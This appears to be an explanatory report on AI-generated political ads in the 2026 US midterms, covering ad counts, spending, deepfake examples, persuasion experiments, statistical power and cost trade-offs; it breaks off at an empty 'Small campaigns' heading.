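# Why US campaigns keep using AI-generated ads after the 2026 midterms showed little persuasive effect

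## AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms: what they were, who ran them and how much was spent

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates, party committees and outside groups ran more than 200 ads made wholly or partly with generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures, video and speech on request. Outside groups are organisations, such as super PACs, that pay for election ads but are not the candidate's own campaign. Together, these advertisers spent well over $100 million showing the ads, a type that had barely existed two years earlier. NPR argued in November 2026 that such ads are likely to stay although they did not sway voters. This is odd, since campaigns normally pay to show ads in the hope of winning votes. The argument should be tested against experiments that measure how these ads affect opinion and against campaign professionals' reasons for continuing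 to use them.

In this report, an AI-generated ad is a political ad in which generative AI made or altered any part of the images, video or voice. An ad's persuasive effect is the change it causes in viewers' vote choice or rating of a candidate. A study that detects no such change has a null result. This doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a real effect may be too small for the study to detect.

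### How an ad gets made and shown

A consultant writes an ad's script, often only 30 seconds long, from polling and research into the opponent's record. A production team then films new scenes or gathers old clips, photographs and stock footage, records a voice-over and edits the pieces together. The sponsor's production cost covers this work, and its placement spending goes to broadcasters and platforms for showing the ad. In a large statewide race, placement usually costs far more than production.

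Most placement money still goes to television. Broadcast and cable accounted for about 61% of political ad spending up to 28 October, down from nearly 72% in the 2022 cycle, according to Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026), which quotes The Wrap. Streaming more than doubled its take and overtook cable. Sponsors can also post videos on their own social-media accounts without paying for placement, so an ad's reach may not match the money behind it.

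Campaigns can use generative AI at every stage before an ad is placed. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, mentions drafting scripts, cutting voice-overs and off-screen work such as data analysis. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% the year before. An ad that a consultant scripts with a chatbot and then films in the ordinary way is not AI-generated in the sense above, which requires synthetic pictures or a synthetic voice. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes a range of synthetic content, from a handshake that replaces a stock clip to the likeness of a candidate.

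### Deepfakes, caricatures and touch-ups

A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Several appeared in the US Senate race in Texas. In one, from the campaign of the Republican nominee, state attorney general Ken Paxton, the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and decrees six genders. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes how the synthetic Talarico starts with a pen and ends in crayon, drawing his own crowned face on top of an open Bible. At the 20-second mark, a notice at the bottom of the screen discloses that AI generated some of the video. Talarico had spoken publicly about these subjects. The ad combined his remarks, took some out of context and changed some of the wording, according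 to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud posts that the real Talarico had written on X (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*). In Maine, an ad in the governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

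Other ads make no attempt to pass for real. Axios describes the cartoonish spots for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as closer to memes than to deepfakes. Another ad put Wesley Hunt, a Republican congressman from Texas, into fake scenes with a Pomeranian in his arms to mock him as a "show dog", as the California television station KEYT reported. The border between caricature and deepfake is not clean. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published a video in which a lifelike Talarico in a dress sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music* about transgender children. By the definition that is a deepfake, yet few viewers would take it for a recording. (Some might still take it for a fair account of his views, which it was not: Tuquero notes that Talarico opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.)

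Touch-ups, such as a generated filler shot, a tidier background or a fuller room, are the hardest use of AI to spot. The Senate primary campaign of Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, would not answer directly when local media asked whether AI had generated an image of Crockett with a massive crowd, according to KEYT. Viewers usually cannot tell whether AI was used in such cases, and researchers often cannot either.

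A null result for one of these kinds of AI ad does not apply to the others, because they work in different ways. A realistic deepfake might change minds by deceiving people. A caricature can only work as a cartoon does, by ridicule or by being memorable. A synthetic handshake leaves the ad's message unchanged and saves filming a real one.

### The count and its limits

The best running tally comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. In late May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported 33 AI-generated ads, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April, and at least $19.7 million in spending on them. By mid-June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described such clips as ubiquitous. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) put the total at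 164 ads and just under $80 million. Its count through October 11 was 220 ads in 34 states and more than $137 million. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited the higher figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Source |
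|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | not given | under $50,000 | not given | not given | Greenwood |
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | Rogelberg |
| 12 November 2026 | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given | Deck |

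The spending figure in the last row probably continues Wesleyan's series. Deck credits Poynter and does not name Wesleyan, but the comparison with 2024 (more than 3,000 times as much) fits Wesleyan's baseline. The 90% is harder to reconcile with that series. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% in a month, the list would have had to gain about 200 new ads, all Republican. The 90% more likely describes spending, where the Republican share was already 88%. Either way, roughly nine-tenths is a fair summary of the Republican share of spending.

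Wesleyan's researchers found the ads through news reports of AI in campaign ads, labels disclosing that an ad used AI, and reports from AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks advertising. Their coders, who watch political ads in bulk, also flagged suspicious visuals, and by September the team was confirming those flags before adding an ad to the list. The researchers searched broadcast television, digital platforms and connected TV (television delivered over the internet).

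These figures are minimums. No federal rule requires a label, and most of the ads on the list had none, so the count leaves out any AI touch-up that the coders and the press missed. The platforms' own archives are of limited help. *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes researchers searching the Meta and Google ad archives by eye for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They could not filter for it because the exported data left out the AI labels. Their own archive ended up with 71 examples.

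A method that relies on news reports and labels will also catch conspicuous ads more reliably than subtle ones. Deepfakes and caricatures therefore probably make up a larger share of the list than of all campaign videos that use AI.

The growth over the year is real but perhaps not quite as steep as the table suggests. The coders had only just begun in May, so some of the later additions may be ads that were already running but had not been checked. The 2024 baseline may also be too low. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) used comprehensive data on that year's television ads, so those ads could have been checked for AI. But the same three scholars direct the Wesleyan project, which introduced its AI tracking as a new line of analysis in May 2026, and it is not obvious that anyone searched the 2024 ads as hard. Even if the true 2024 total were ten times the recorded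 one, it would be half a million dollars. Tuquero also cites research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public.

The $187 million is almost certainly the amount spent on placing ads that contained some AI. Wesleyan uses AdImpact's estimate for each ad it identifies, and AdImpact breaks its estimates down by medium, including broadcast, cable, radio and Meta. These estimates don't include what a sponsor paid an editor or a software company. If an ad with $2 million of airtime contains one synthetic shot, the full $2 million goes into the total, so the total doesn't measure how much the ads depended on AI.

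AdImpact put total political ad spending for the cycle at more than $12 billion. Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, reports that this was the first time midterm spending exceeded that of a presidential cycle. Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) gives the more exact figure in its title, citing CNBC. On those figures, ads with known AI content accounted for about 1.6% of spending. That share is small enough that a failure to detect any effect of AI on the results would be unsurprising.

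### Who paid

Republicans dominate the list by too wide a margin for their overall ad spending to explain. They outspent Democrats on ads this cycle, for the first time in over a decade according to Political Wire, but by much less than the seven-to-one ratio on the list. In the October count, Democrats paid for 12% of the AI-generated ads. The ads that came from neither party were from independents and issue groups.

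Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan directors, told Rogelberg that the gap reflects Republicans' friendlier view of the technology. Republican leaders, including Donald Trump, have openly supported building AI infrastructure, and Ridout expects Republican voters to react neutrally or favourably to an ad made with AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that an administration that uses AI imagery in its everyday communication makes the practice look normal. Among political professionals, more Republicans than Democrats report using AI daily. These explanations are plausible, but they describe the climate in which consultants work, and none isolates a cause.

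Higher prices may explain a little of the gap between the Republican share of ads (81%) and of spending (88%). Outside groups generally pay more than candidates for the same television slot, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Republicans relied more on outside groups in 2026 and so paid more per ad, as Ridout explains in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

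Those groups paid for most of the advertising in the biggest Senate races, with 82% of ad spending in Ohio and 77% in Texas between 28 September and 11 October. In that fortnight, Paxton's campaign spent about $670,000 on ads, while Talarico's spent $16.6 million and outside groups spent $74 million. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), Paxton's campaign had spent almost nothing in the three weeks after Labor Day, apart from about $800,000 in coordination with the party. Newspapers abroad were still describing its Genesis ad in late October, although the campaign was buying hardly any airtime of its own. Citizens for Sanity released six AI-generated videos about Talarico within several days in June, and most of them together appeared on Facebook users' screens roughly 1.4 million times. Placement spending is a poor guide to how many people saw ads like these.

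### AI in everyday campaign material

Paid video is the most conspicuous part of what campaigns publish. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked at campaign websites, posts on X and emails. They collected what they could find from 12,977 candidates who stood in general elections for federal, state or city office between 2023 and 2025. They checked the text with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, and the images with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. Posts on X had the highest rate for text, at 8.2%, and emails the lowest, at 3.7%.

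The image figure is a weak estimate of the actual share of AI-generated images. The researchers tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated, and compared its classifications with the earlier labels. It missed about a third of the AI-generated images (16.5% of the sample) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the real ones (5.2% of the sample). A detector with that error rate could flag 6% of a collection that contained no AI images, but its misses could also make the figure too low. The text figure is more reliable because independent evaluations have found that Pangram seldom mistakes human writing for AI, though the researchers urge caution about short posts on X.

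Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each campaign from 0 (no AI) to 1 (only AI) and found that the average rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House. A steady error rate would not by itself produce that rise, but some of it may come from differences in which states held elections. Regular elections filled 5,807 state legislative seats across 44 states in 2024, but only 180 in two states in 2025, plus 95 special elections.

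Campaigns' spending reports were also a poor guide to who used AI. The researchers found 129 candidates who reported spending on AI tools, mostly for outreach and logistics. Only four had paid for a tool that can generate images or graphics. The detectors found no AI content in about half of the 129 campaigns.

Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, the clearest difference between types of candidate. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats, a gap of 0.003 on the scale and much smaller than the split in paid ads. Democratic campaigns were using the technology at nearly the same rate as Republican ones in places where few voters would notice, so it is hard to argue that they had stayed away from it. The sample leaves out video and ends before 2026, so the gap between the parties may have widened since.

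## What the evidence says about whether the ads moved voters

No published study appears to have measured how the AI-generated ads of 2026 affected votes. The usual method is a randomised ad test, which assigns people by chance to see an ad or not and then compares their answers. Campaigns may have tested their own AI-generated ads this way, but they seldom release the results.

Most of the public evidence is opinion. Dartmouth's *AI has invaded LA mayor's race. Some fear it's just beginning* (2026) quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who saw far more fear about AI's effects in politics than evidence of them. Months before the election, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that, according to strategists and experts, the ads appeared to be effective. The newspaper cited a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfakes and the deepfakes affected their opinions, but this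 does not show that the campaign ads won votes. As late as 24 October, Dale Leal described the electoral impact as yet to be seen.

The claim that the ads did not sway voters is an inference. It can mean that the ads had no effect, that they had no more effect than conventional ads, or that the candidates who used them lost. To test for any effect, researchers need a control group that sees no political ad. To test whether AI made the ads more or less persuasive, they need to compare AI-made ads with human-made ones. Election results show which candidates lost but provide very little evidence of why.

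### Why a lost race proves little

If the deepfakes of James Talarico in the Texas Senate race had moved one voter in a hundred from him to Ken Paxton, they would have moved about 80,000 people at the 2022 midterm turnout of about eight million. That would have changed the winner only if Talarico would otherwise have won by less than about two points. The election result alone therefore can't show whether the ads moved voters.

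The deepfakes also ran alongside many other ads, much of that advertising from Talarico's campaign and outside groups. Ads from opposing sides can each move voters without changing the result. Ridout and colleagues found that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump ran almost the same amount of television advertising in 2024. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone if only Trump had advertised, so his win does not show that Harris's ads had no effect.

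Election wins and losses are weak evidence of whether AI-generated ads moved voters. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an ad in a Republican primary in Kentucky showed a synthetic Thomas Massie, the sitting congressman, holding hands with the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checking into a hotel. Massie lost, according to an editor's note to a reprint of McLaughlin's *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (2026). But Trump had backed Massie's challenger, Ed Gallrein, and deepfake ads attacked Gallrein too, according to a Louisville Public Media story that PolitiFact (2026) lists among its sources. One target of deepfakes was therefore bound to lose. The results of the Texas primaries are hard to interpret for much the same reason, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates there using AI to mock their opponents and dramatise their attacks.

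Adding up races across the country does not separate the effect of AI-generated ads from the effect of party, because about nine-tenths of the money behind the ads was Republican. Comparing candidates who had such ads on their side with candidates who did not is close to comparing Republicans with Democrats. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms. By late May, when Wesleyan's researchers had found only a few dozen AI-generated ads, the Express Tribune was already describing Democrats as well placed to win the House.

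*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by "AI super PACs" lost. These groups fight AI regulation and are named for the industry whose interests they promote, so the defeats are not evidence about whether ads made with AI move voters.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar people see different ads. But they would measure the combined effect of a sponsor's ads, because a group that runs a deepfake often runs conventional ads in the same market.

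### How much an ordinary ad does

Each AI-generated ad probably had only a small effect on votes, as is normal for campaign advertising. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day did change opinions when they were measured immediately afterward, but those effects faded.

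Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck used surveys to test ads from the 2016 presidential race during the campaign. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 people, the average ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and promotional ads, and among Democrats and Republicans.

The largest collection of evidence comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns could not leave out the tests that went badly.

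| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of ads' true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

An effect of 0.8 points means that if 1,000 people watch the ad and 1,000 similar people do not, about eight more of the viewers will choose the sponsor's candidate. The right-hand column shows how far an ad's effect typically was from the average. It was common for an ad to be 50% more or less persuasive than average.

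These figures are best read as upper limits. Respondents saw the ad as part of a survey and answered right afterwards, whereas viewers at home can leave the room, see the other side's ads and forget what they watched. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field, which would help explain why their averages are above zero while Kalla and Broockman's is not. Small effects can still matter when millions of people see an ad. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, choosing an above-average ad over a below-average one could easily decide a close election.

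Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether an ad's features, such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, predicted its effect. They tested some of the consultants' own theories too, including the worry that ads that look amateurish or cheap do worse. They found at best limited evidence for any of these ideas, and features that went with stronger effects in 2018 did not in 2020. If anger, testimonials and polish do not reliably change how persuasive an ad is, there is no strong reason to expect that synthetic footage will.

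As well as changing whom people vote for, an attack ad might keep them at home or bring them out to vote. Aggarwal et al. (2023) describe conflicting older research, in which some studies linked negative campaigning to higher turnout and others found no relationship. A test that measures only which candidate people prefer would miss such effects.

### What a null result can rule out

Suppose that someone does run a randomised test of an AI-generated ad, with 1,000 people who see it and 1,000 who do not, and that support for the candidate is near 50% in both groups. The margin of error on the difference between the groups, at the usual 95% level, is

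1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

If support is identical in the two groups, the test has a null result, which is consistent with any effect from a 4.4-point loss to a 4.4-point gain. A loss is worth considering because FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) argues that such ads may backfire. The result would rule out a gain of, say, 6 points, which would be extraordinary for any political ad. An effect of 2.3 points, the highest of the three averages in the Swayable archive, would be well within the margin.

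The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so precise estimates require very large samples. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 19,200 people in each group. Even that would not be enough to reliably detect the effect of a typical presidential ad. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points, each group needs about 61,000 people.

Researchers can use fewer respondents if they record each person's party and earlier preferences and adjust for them, which removes much of the noise, or if they pool many ads, as Hewitt and colleagues did. But a single commercial test is usually small. Grow Progress, a company that sells randomised message tests, advertises studies with 1,000 to 2,000 respondents. Even with 2,000, a test of one ad would have two groups of 1,000, as in the example.

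Null results are therefore common for ads made without AI. In slides about its archive, Swayable reported that 60% of results were positive, but only 13% were positive and statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. The ads in the archive did work on average, but researchers could detect this only by combining the tests that campaigns had run on individual ads.

Whether a study detects persuasion depends on its questions as well as its sample. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots covertly argued for or against a universal basic income. One question, asked as a yes-or-no vote, showed an estimated shift of 1 point among 2,566 people (95% range −1.6 to 3.7), which by itself is a null result. When three questions with five-point scales were combined, the same people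 showed a small shift that was just large enough to detect. A study of the midterm ads that recorded only vote choice could miss a change in how voters rated a candidate.

### AI-made ads against human-made ads

To decide whether to use AI for its next ad, a campaign needs to compare the effect of an AI-generated ad with that of the ad it would otherwise have made. Even a precise estimate of the AI-generated ad's effect is not enough on its own. A few experiments have attempted this comparison, all before the 2026 general election.

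The most direct political test comes from Higher Ground Labs, which has an interest in the result because it funds Democratic and progressive campaign technology. In August 2024 it asked several agencies to make short video and image ads about abortion meant to influence the presidential vote. The agencies worked in four groups, each using more AI than the last. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports tests of 15 ads against a placebo, with 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. Ads made with AI's help sometimes performed as well as human-made ones, but not consistently. Results improved as the use of AI increased, and the researchers saw no backlash.

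The total sample was large, but it was split into 16 groups. If the groups were about equal, each had about 2,400 people, and the simple margin of error on a comparison between two ads was just under 3 points, which is more than the effect of a typical presidential ad. Pooling the ads in each lane would narrow the margin, but different agencies made the ads, and Higher Ground Labs notes that teams with more AI expertise did better. The improvement from lane to lane may be due as much to the teams as to the software. "AI" here also included help with drafting and editing, so some of the ads may have contained no synthetic pictures or voices.

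Grow Progress and Trilogy Interactive, a Democratic agency, kept an ad's video the same and changed only the voice-over, using a human man, a human woman, a male AI voice or a female AI voice. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* covers two such tests, apparently from August 2023. An ad about drug prices raised Democratic vote choice by 9 points with the human woman, 7 with the human man, 9 with the male AI voice and 1 with the female AI voice. For an ad about abortion bans, the change ranged from −3 points with the human woman to +4 with the human man, with both AI voices in between, and most of the differences were statistical noise.

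This design is cleaner than a contest between agencies, but probably much less precise. If the tests were the size Grow Progress now advertises, at most 2,000 people were split among four ads and a placebo, or 400 per group. The simple margin on any comparison would be about 7 points. The female AI voice's poor result on drug prices only just exceeds that, and the same kind of voice was not the weakest in the abortion test. The company did report a significant backlash to both AI voices among men who saw the abortion ad, with losses of 11 and 14 points. But men who heard the human voices also moved away from Democrats, by 5 and 6 points, and the groups of men were smaller still, so it would be rash to conclude that men react worse to synthetic voices.

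The gap is larger in commercial advertising, and it favours human-made ads. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which the research firm Ipsos and two Syracuse University professors showed 3,000 US consumers 10 human-made ads and 10 AI-generated ones. The AI-generated ads were on average about 14% weaker on a measure of short-term effectiveness and 17% weaker on long-term brand equity, the value added by a brand's reputation. Viewers found the human-made ads more entertaining and distinctive, although only a quarter could identify an AI-made ad with some confidence.

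The study tested what consumers preferred and how they responded to brands. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes the short-term measure as a prediction of sales impact, so the study did not observe purchases, let alone votes. The AI-generated ads may also have been at a disadvantage because they were made from creative briefs that the researchers had derived from the brands' original ads. They did best when the message was direct, with a clear problem and a solution, and worst when the ad told a story. Many attack ads are direct in this way, so the average gap may overstate what a campaign would lose by using AI.

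If the 14% gap carried over fully to politics, an ad that would have moved 0.8% of viewers would instead move about 0.7%. Without any statistical adjustment, a test would need about three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two ads. No campaign will run a test that large, so a shortfall that a large consumer brand would take seriously could persist in political advertising for years without anyone being able to prove it.

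Not all consumer studies favour human-made ads. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) asked participants whether they preferred ads by three AI models or human-created ads for a product called the Xphone, and reported "persuasion superiority" for AI. Its result may differ from Ipsos's because of the ads, the models or the questions. A person can also prefer one ad to another without either ad changing what they buy or how they vote.

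*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that AI-written arguments changed attitudes about as much as arguments written by members of the public, which is an easier standard to meet than the work of a professional consultant.

These tests give some support to the claim that AI-made ads work about as well as conventional ones, but very little to the claim that they have no effect. Most of the tests are also old for this technology. A synthetic voice from 2023 or a generated clip from August 2024 poorly represents what campaigns could make in October 2026.

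### Deepfakes against ordinary attacks

In the autumn of 2020, researchers ran two survey experiments with 5,724 people to see whether deepfake videos deceive viewers more than other fabrications do. Watching a deepfake made people think worse of its target, but WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the damage was similar to that from other kinds of fake news and from negative campaign ads made with decades-old technology. People were more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party.

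That result is useful for the midterms because it compares deepfakes with conventional attacks, which is the choice a campaign faces. It suggests that replacing a conventional attack with a deepfake would do about the same harm. But the 2020 videos were cruder than those of 2026, and better fakes might deceive more people.

A team at Utah Valley University tested newer deepfakes in a study published in June 2026. The researchers filmed two colleagues reciting the same script and used AI to replace one colleague's face and voice with the other's, which took a weekend on an old student laptop (TechBuzz News, 2026). They then asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure and showed each person one of four videos, real or fake, for or against the measure. KSL reported the result under the headline *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

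The study had too few participants to rule out a difference between the groups. Its 632 participants were split into four groups of about 158, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is 11 points before any adjustment. Asking people for their view both before and after the video helps, but the study could still have missed a real difference of several points. The ballot measure was also invented, so participants had no settled opinion on it. Voters in a Senate race usually have a party, and many have made up their minds before they see an ad.

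AI-generated ads may hurt a candidate even when viewers know they are fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* in which manipulated clips lowered support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. This makes it harder to dismiss the cartoonish ads of 2026 on the ground that nobody believed them. A notice about AI may also leave some of the damage in place. In the midterms, ads without such a notice accounted for 78% of the spending on AI ads, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

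In all of these experiments, researchers showed a video to people who had agreed to watch, whereas real campaigns have to find their audience first. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2024 elections, cites the difficulty of reaching the right people as one reason generative AI did not have the large effects that many had predicted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes from the lack of real-world examples that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to real life. That is a fair argument against very large effects, which somebody would probably have noticed. It is much weaker against an effect of half a point, which could have occurred in every race with AI-generated ads without showing in any of the results.

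## The case from cost and speed: an ad need not persuade better if it is cheaper to make

If an AI-generated ad persuades about as well as a filmed one, a campaign can reasonably choose whichever costs less. Republicans make this argument in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, describing AI-generated ads as cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. In autumn 2025, a spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that AI could save an operative thousands of dollars and "hours, if not days, of work", and presented this as good stewardship of donors' money.

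The argument is most convincing for campaigns that could not otherwise afford video. Phil Vangelakos, managing partner of the Republican firm Push Digital Group, says in Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* that his company now takes clients it used to turn down. One employee can produce an ad with AI in a few hours, at a price a state house candidate can afford. "It would be foolish not to take that work," he said. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS that the appeal "is about efficiency and it is about cost", because a small campaign without a $200,000 production budget still needs ads for several platforms. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that does not sell ads, made much the same case for campaigns with little money.

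### What the ads cost and how long they take

Most published figures on the cost and speed of AI ads come from people with a business interest in the subject. FP1 Strategies, a Republican ad firm, used AI to make "Name That Nancy", a 30-second ad in the form of a game show, for a super PAC in South Carolina. AI-generated contestants guess whether a quotation comes from Nancy Mace, a Republican running for governor, or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker. Trent Wisecup, a partner at FP1, told Campaigns & Elections that the firm made the ad in a day (*'A Parody Tool'*). *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*, in the same publication, includes figures from David Naffis, who runs Adwave, a television advertising platform for small businesses and local campaigns.

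DesignRush, a marketing trade site, gives a commercial example in *Kalshi's $2K NBA Finals AI Ad Shows Why Big-Budget Commercials Are Dying*. The only figures from an official record are in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). It cites a federal filing that lists $12,187.50 for media production and $80,000 for media, both spent against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. A group called The Front Line Action had published an AI-generated video attacking El-Sayed. The payments are probably linked to that video, but this is unconfirmed because the filing does not name an ad.

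| Who gave the figure | What they sell | Filmed ad | AI-generated ad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Vangelakos, Push Digital | Republican campaign services | $20,000–30,000 | a few hours of one employee's time | Campaigns & Elections |
| Trent Wisecup, FP1 | Republican ads | a weeklong shoot, plus actors and a set | one day, for the production fee alone | Campaigns & Elections |
| David Naffis, Adwave | a TV ad platform | weeks | hours, from hundreds of dollars | Campaigns & Elections |
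| DesignRush, on Kalshi | marketing news | $250,000 or more | $2,000 | DesignRush |
| Federal filing, Michigan | nothing | not given | $12,187.50, if the payment was for the AI video | EconoTimes |

None of these is a controlled comparison, in which a sponsor makes the same ad with and without AI and publishes both costs. The saving depends heavily on what the AI-generated ad replaces. Filming a game show with a studio audience is expensive, but an ordinary attack ad made of news clips, photographs and a voice-over needs no crew or actors, so AI can save much less on it.

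### What AI removes and what remains

For an ad that would otherwise need filming, AI can replace the crew, the location, the performers and the licences for stock footage. It also reduces the need for reshoots, because the editor can generate a new scene the same afternoon if the client dislikes the first. The consultants' association, AAPC (2025), found in a survey about 2024 that members were using AI to save time and to produce visuals and voice-overs, and that they expected its role in media production to grow.

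Even with AI, someone still has to write the script, check the claims, edit the ad, get the client's approval and buy the airtime. AI also adds some legal work, since 30 states require some kind of disclaimer on AI content in political ads, according to Greenwood. Eric Wilson of the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation mentions these varying state laws in Campaigns & Elections' *How Digital Pros Are Thinking About AI-Driven Advertising*, and adds that candidates would struggle to approve ads that software generates for each viewer. A single finished ad avoids that problem, but the candidate still has to watch and approve it.

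Writing the script may even take longer with AI. Wisecup, whose firm made the game show in a day, wrote a week after the election that AI had added "significant hours" to his work week. In *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), he says he used to write a script a client would approve in about five minutes. He now revises each script for a big campaign until Google's Gemini, which he has trained on 125 of his award-winning ads, gives it an A. He then asks Anthropic's Claude for a second grade, and on important projects he also tests the script on simulated voters. This doesn't contradict his account of the game show, which was about producing pictures rather than deciding what the ad should say, but it suggests that some of the time AI saves in production goes back into the script.

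### A break-even calculation

How much persuasive effect can a sponsor afford to lose in return for a cheaper ad? Suppose it has a fixed budget *B* for making and showing one ad. A filmed ad costs *F* to make and an AI-generated ad costs *A*, which leaves *B* − *F* or *B* − *A* for placement. If each showing costs the same and adds the same amount of persuasion, the AI-generated ad is the better buy as long as its loss of effect per showing is less than

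(*F* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*).

The table below is illustrative but uses reported prices. The filmed ad costs $30,000, the top of Vangelakos's range. The AI-generated ad costs either $2,000, as in the Kalshi example, or $12,187.50, as in the Michigan filing. The $2,000 figure also fits Vangelakos's description, since ten hours of an employee's time would cost that much at an assumed $200 an hour.

| Budget for one ad | Extra showings if AI costs $2,000 | Loss of effect at which AI breaks even | Same, if AI costs $12,187.50 |
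|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 140% | 58% | 47% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| $200,000 | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| $1,000,000 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| $5,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

If the sponsor has $50,000 and spends $2,000 of it making an AI-generated ad, it can buy 2.4 times as many showings as it could with a filmed ad. The AI-generated ad can then be less than half as persuasive per showing and still have a larger total effect. With a budget of $1 million, it has a smaller total effect than the filmed ad if it is more than about 2.8% less persuasive per showing.

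AI-generated ads had a 14% shortfall in the Ipsos consumer study. As a rough guide, if AI-generated political ads had the same shortfall, they would be the better buy only for budgets below about $202,000, or about $139,000 at the higher production price.

The same calculation applies to the Michigan payments. If they were for the El-Sayed video, the sponsor spent $92,187.50 in all. A $30,000 filmed ad would have left about $62,000 for media instead of $80,000, so the AI-generated ad was worth choosing unless it was more than 22% less persuasive than the filmed one.

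The formula somewhat overstates AI's advantage at the bottom of the range. A small district has few voters, and the tenth showing to the same household probably does less than the first, so 2.4 times the showings will produce less than 2.4 times the effect. If an ad puts viewers off its sponsor, showing it more often does more harm.

### Small campaigns

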